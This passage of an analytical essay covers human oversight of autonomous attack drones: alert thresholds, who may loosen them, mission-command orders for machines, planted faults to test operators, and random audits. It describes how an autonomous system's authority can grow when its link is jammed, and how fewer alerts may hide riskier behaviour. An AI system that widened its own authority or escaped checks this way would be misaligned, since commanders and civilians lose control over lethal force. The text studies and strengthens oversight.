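Commanders can also use the remedies in sequence. If five drones report the same cause within a minute, all the attack drones could hold fire automatically. The operator would deal with urgent cases while the reserve operators got ready, and the force would then bring the drones back six at a time. If all 20 came back at once while the dust lasted, the surge would start again. The AutoPractices Project calls a deliberate slowdown "tactical patience". Higher headquarters has to agree to the slowdown in advance, because a unit whose superiors still expect 50 targets by evening will try to make up the lost time.

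### Who may lower the threshold

An easier option for an officer with 180 alerts an hour is to lower the competence threshold. Suppose that lowering it from 80 to 60 percent removes 120 of the alerts. The operator is back to 60 an hour, as before the weather changed. But if the drones are right in only 70 percent of those 120 cases, they now make 36 mistakes an hour without alerting the operator.

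Waymo also cut its cars' requests after the blackout. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025) reports that an update was meant to help the cars recognise large outages and act more "decisively", without overwhelming the remote staff. This is a sound remedy if the cars have better information. But cars that just took more risks would also send fewer requests, so the number of requests alone isn't enough to tell which change Waymo made. Outsiders don't have that number anyway, because none of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered an inquiry by Senator Ed Markey disclosed how often remote workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A military unit that wants fewer alerts from its drones should therefore have to show that the drones make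 fewer mistakes.

Some thresholds are too cautious, and too many false alarms can hide the real ones, so commanders need a way to change the thresholds. Anyone on shift should be able to make the drones hand over decisions more often. Only the officer who authorised the weapon's use should be able to approve fewer handovers, not the officer whose operator is overwhelmed. The authorising officer should first see a sample of recent cases from current conditions. Even if analysts find no mistakes in 50 such cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent. In the AutoPractices toolkit, political and strategic leaders decide before development begins how much risk to accept. Commanders could then set stricter thresholds than those leaders chose, but not looser ones.

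Getting this approval may take too long in a battle. Richard and colleagues point to change plans for medical devices, in which the American regulator approves a limited range of modifications in advance. A commander could similarly approve a threshold of 75 percent for armoured vehicles in open country, for at most six hours and never in a town. They also recommend that any remaining uncertainty have an owner and an expiry condition. The order would therefore name the officer responsible for the permission, which would lapse as soon as it snowed. The threshold should not adjust automatically to recent results, because a slow decline in performance would then become normal.

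### Giving a machine a commander's intent

These rules may seem to conflict with "mission command", the philosophy most Western armies profess. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of a mission and how much risk to accept, and subordinates work out how to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to machines. It argues that constant human control wastes the speed of autonomous systems and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

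Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden one. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises, and must send a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the travel time. When dust forces it to slow down, adding 2 to 3 percent, it carries on and reports the delay. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends the commander a request, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves this afterwards.

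The order has features worth copying for a weapon. Its limits are numbers the vehicle can measure, and the vehicle repeats its orders before leaving, so the commander can correct a misunderstanding. But the vehicle's authority grows when the link fails. That may be right for an ambulance, because the soldier could die while it waits. Under the same rule, an enemy could widen an attack drone's authority by jamming it, and approval afterwards can't undo a strike. An order to an armed drone should therefore reduce what the drone may attack when the link fails.

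Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, doesn't carry over to machines. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle that has performed well, but the vehicle can't trust the commander in return. This matters more than they acknowledge. Commanders give human subordinates freedom partly because those people can question a bad order, recognise when it no longer fits the situation, and answer for the result. A machine is least able to recognise that an order no longer fits when it has left its tested conditions, which is when it most needs to.

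### Checking the operators' work

Richard and colleagues describe an officer who approves or rejects the moves an AI system proposes for military units. The officer has to judge as many proposals as the system produces, and has the least time for each when the fighting is heaviest. The approval rate rises if the system improves, but also if the officer starts approving proposals out of habit. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend counting rejections and recording the reasons for them.

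It doesn't say how many rejections would be enough. Its main evidence is a review of 240 published testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO, and it leaves the testing of human supervision to later research. It concludes that promises of human oversight are based on an operator's presence, rather than evidence of effective supervision, until there are criteria for testing that supervision.

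A force could produce some of that evidence by planting faults during an exercise. The staff would mix in recorded cases with wrong labels, such as a bus marked as an armoured vehicle, without telling the operators which ones. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of weapons into screeners' X-ray images. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted faults, the catch rate is 80 percent, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 58 to 92 percent. The staff would also need to include strange-looking pictures with correct labels, or operators would learn to reject anything unusual.

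The AutoPractices toolkit recommends training on normal cases, ambiguous cases and "outright system failures". During training, the staff could also triple the number of alerts without warning and see whether anyone lowers the threshold without permission. In a live operation, planted cases must not be connected to any weapon, and the staff should stop using them during a surge because each one would take 45 seconds away from a real alert.

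Staff can learn more from rejection rates by comparing them across conditions. Suppose an operator rejects 8 percent of recommendations in quiet hours and 2 percent during a dust storm. The machine is probably less accurate in the dust, so the operator should be rejecting more. The drop suggests that the operator is approving recommendations too hastily to judge them properly. Commanders should not set a target for rejections, because operators could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

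None of this covers the cases the drones settled themselves. Suppose they settled 1,000 in a day, and analysts check 100 of these at random against other sources and find four mistakes. That suggests about 40 mistakes in all, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 98. At three minutes a case, the check takes five hours of work. The analysts should also review every strike, since a random sample could miss the few cases in which someone died. If the drones are wrong about as often in the cases they settle as in those they hand over, the competence signal isn't identifying the cases they are likely to get wrong, and the force should stop relying on it.

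The toolkit suggests that a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts then decide whether to keep using, pause, update or retire a system. The panel would meet too late to help in a battle, so the commander also needs a rule for stopping, such as suspending the drones' permission to attack if the daily sample contains more than a set number of mistakes.

### Whether commanders under fire would follow the rules

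Many soldiers would object that nobody under fire will look for a second signature or review a sample of 50 cases. A unit that is losing people will want every weapon working and will silence whatever gets in the way. If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike strengthens the objection, because the commanders who bypassed the warnings were under much less pressure than a platoon in a firefight.

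The rules should not depend on anyone finding time to follow them. If the system only shows a warning, the strike goes ahead when a busy commander ignores it. If the drone instead loses its permission to attack when the competence signal drops, it will hold fire unless the commander acts. The commander can pause the drones with one button, but loosening the rule takes more effort and a second person's approval. Staff away from the fighting should do the sampling and set the thresholds before the battle and between engagements. Soldiers can follow a simple rule under fire if they have practised it often enough, as gun crews do with "check firing".

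The orders should also include a narrow exception for a unit about to lose its position, such as letting a swarm keep attacking enemy drones while its competence signal is low. Otherwise soldiers will invent their own exception during the attack, probably a broader one.

This reply works better for a hurried commander than for a determined one. A senior officer who thinks the alerts cause more deaths than they prevent has the authority to lower the threshold before the battle. The procedure can't prevent that, but the officer would have to sign an order with an expiry date, and investigators could later compare the order with what the drones hit.
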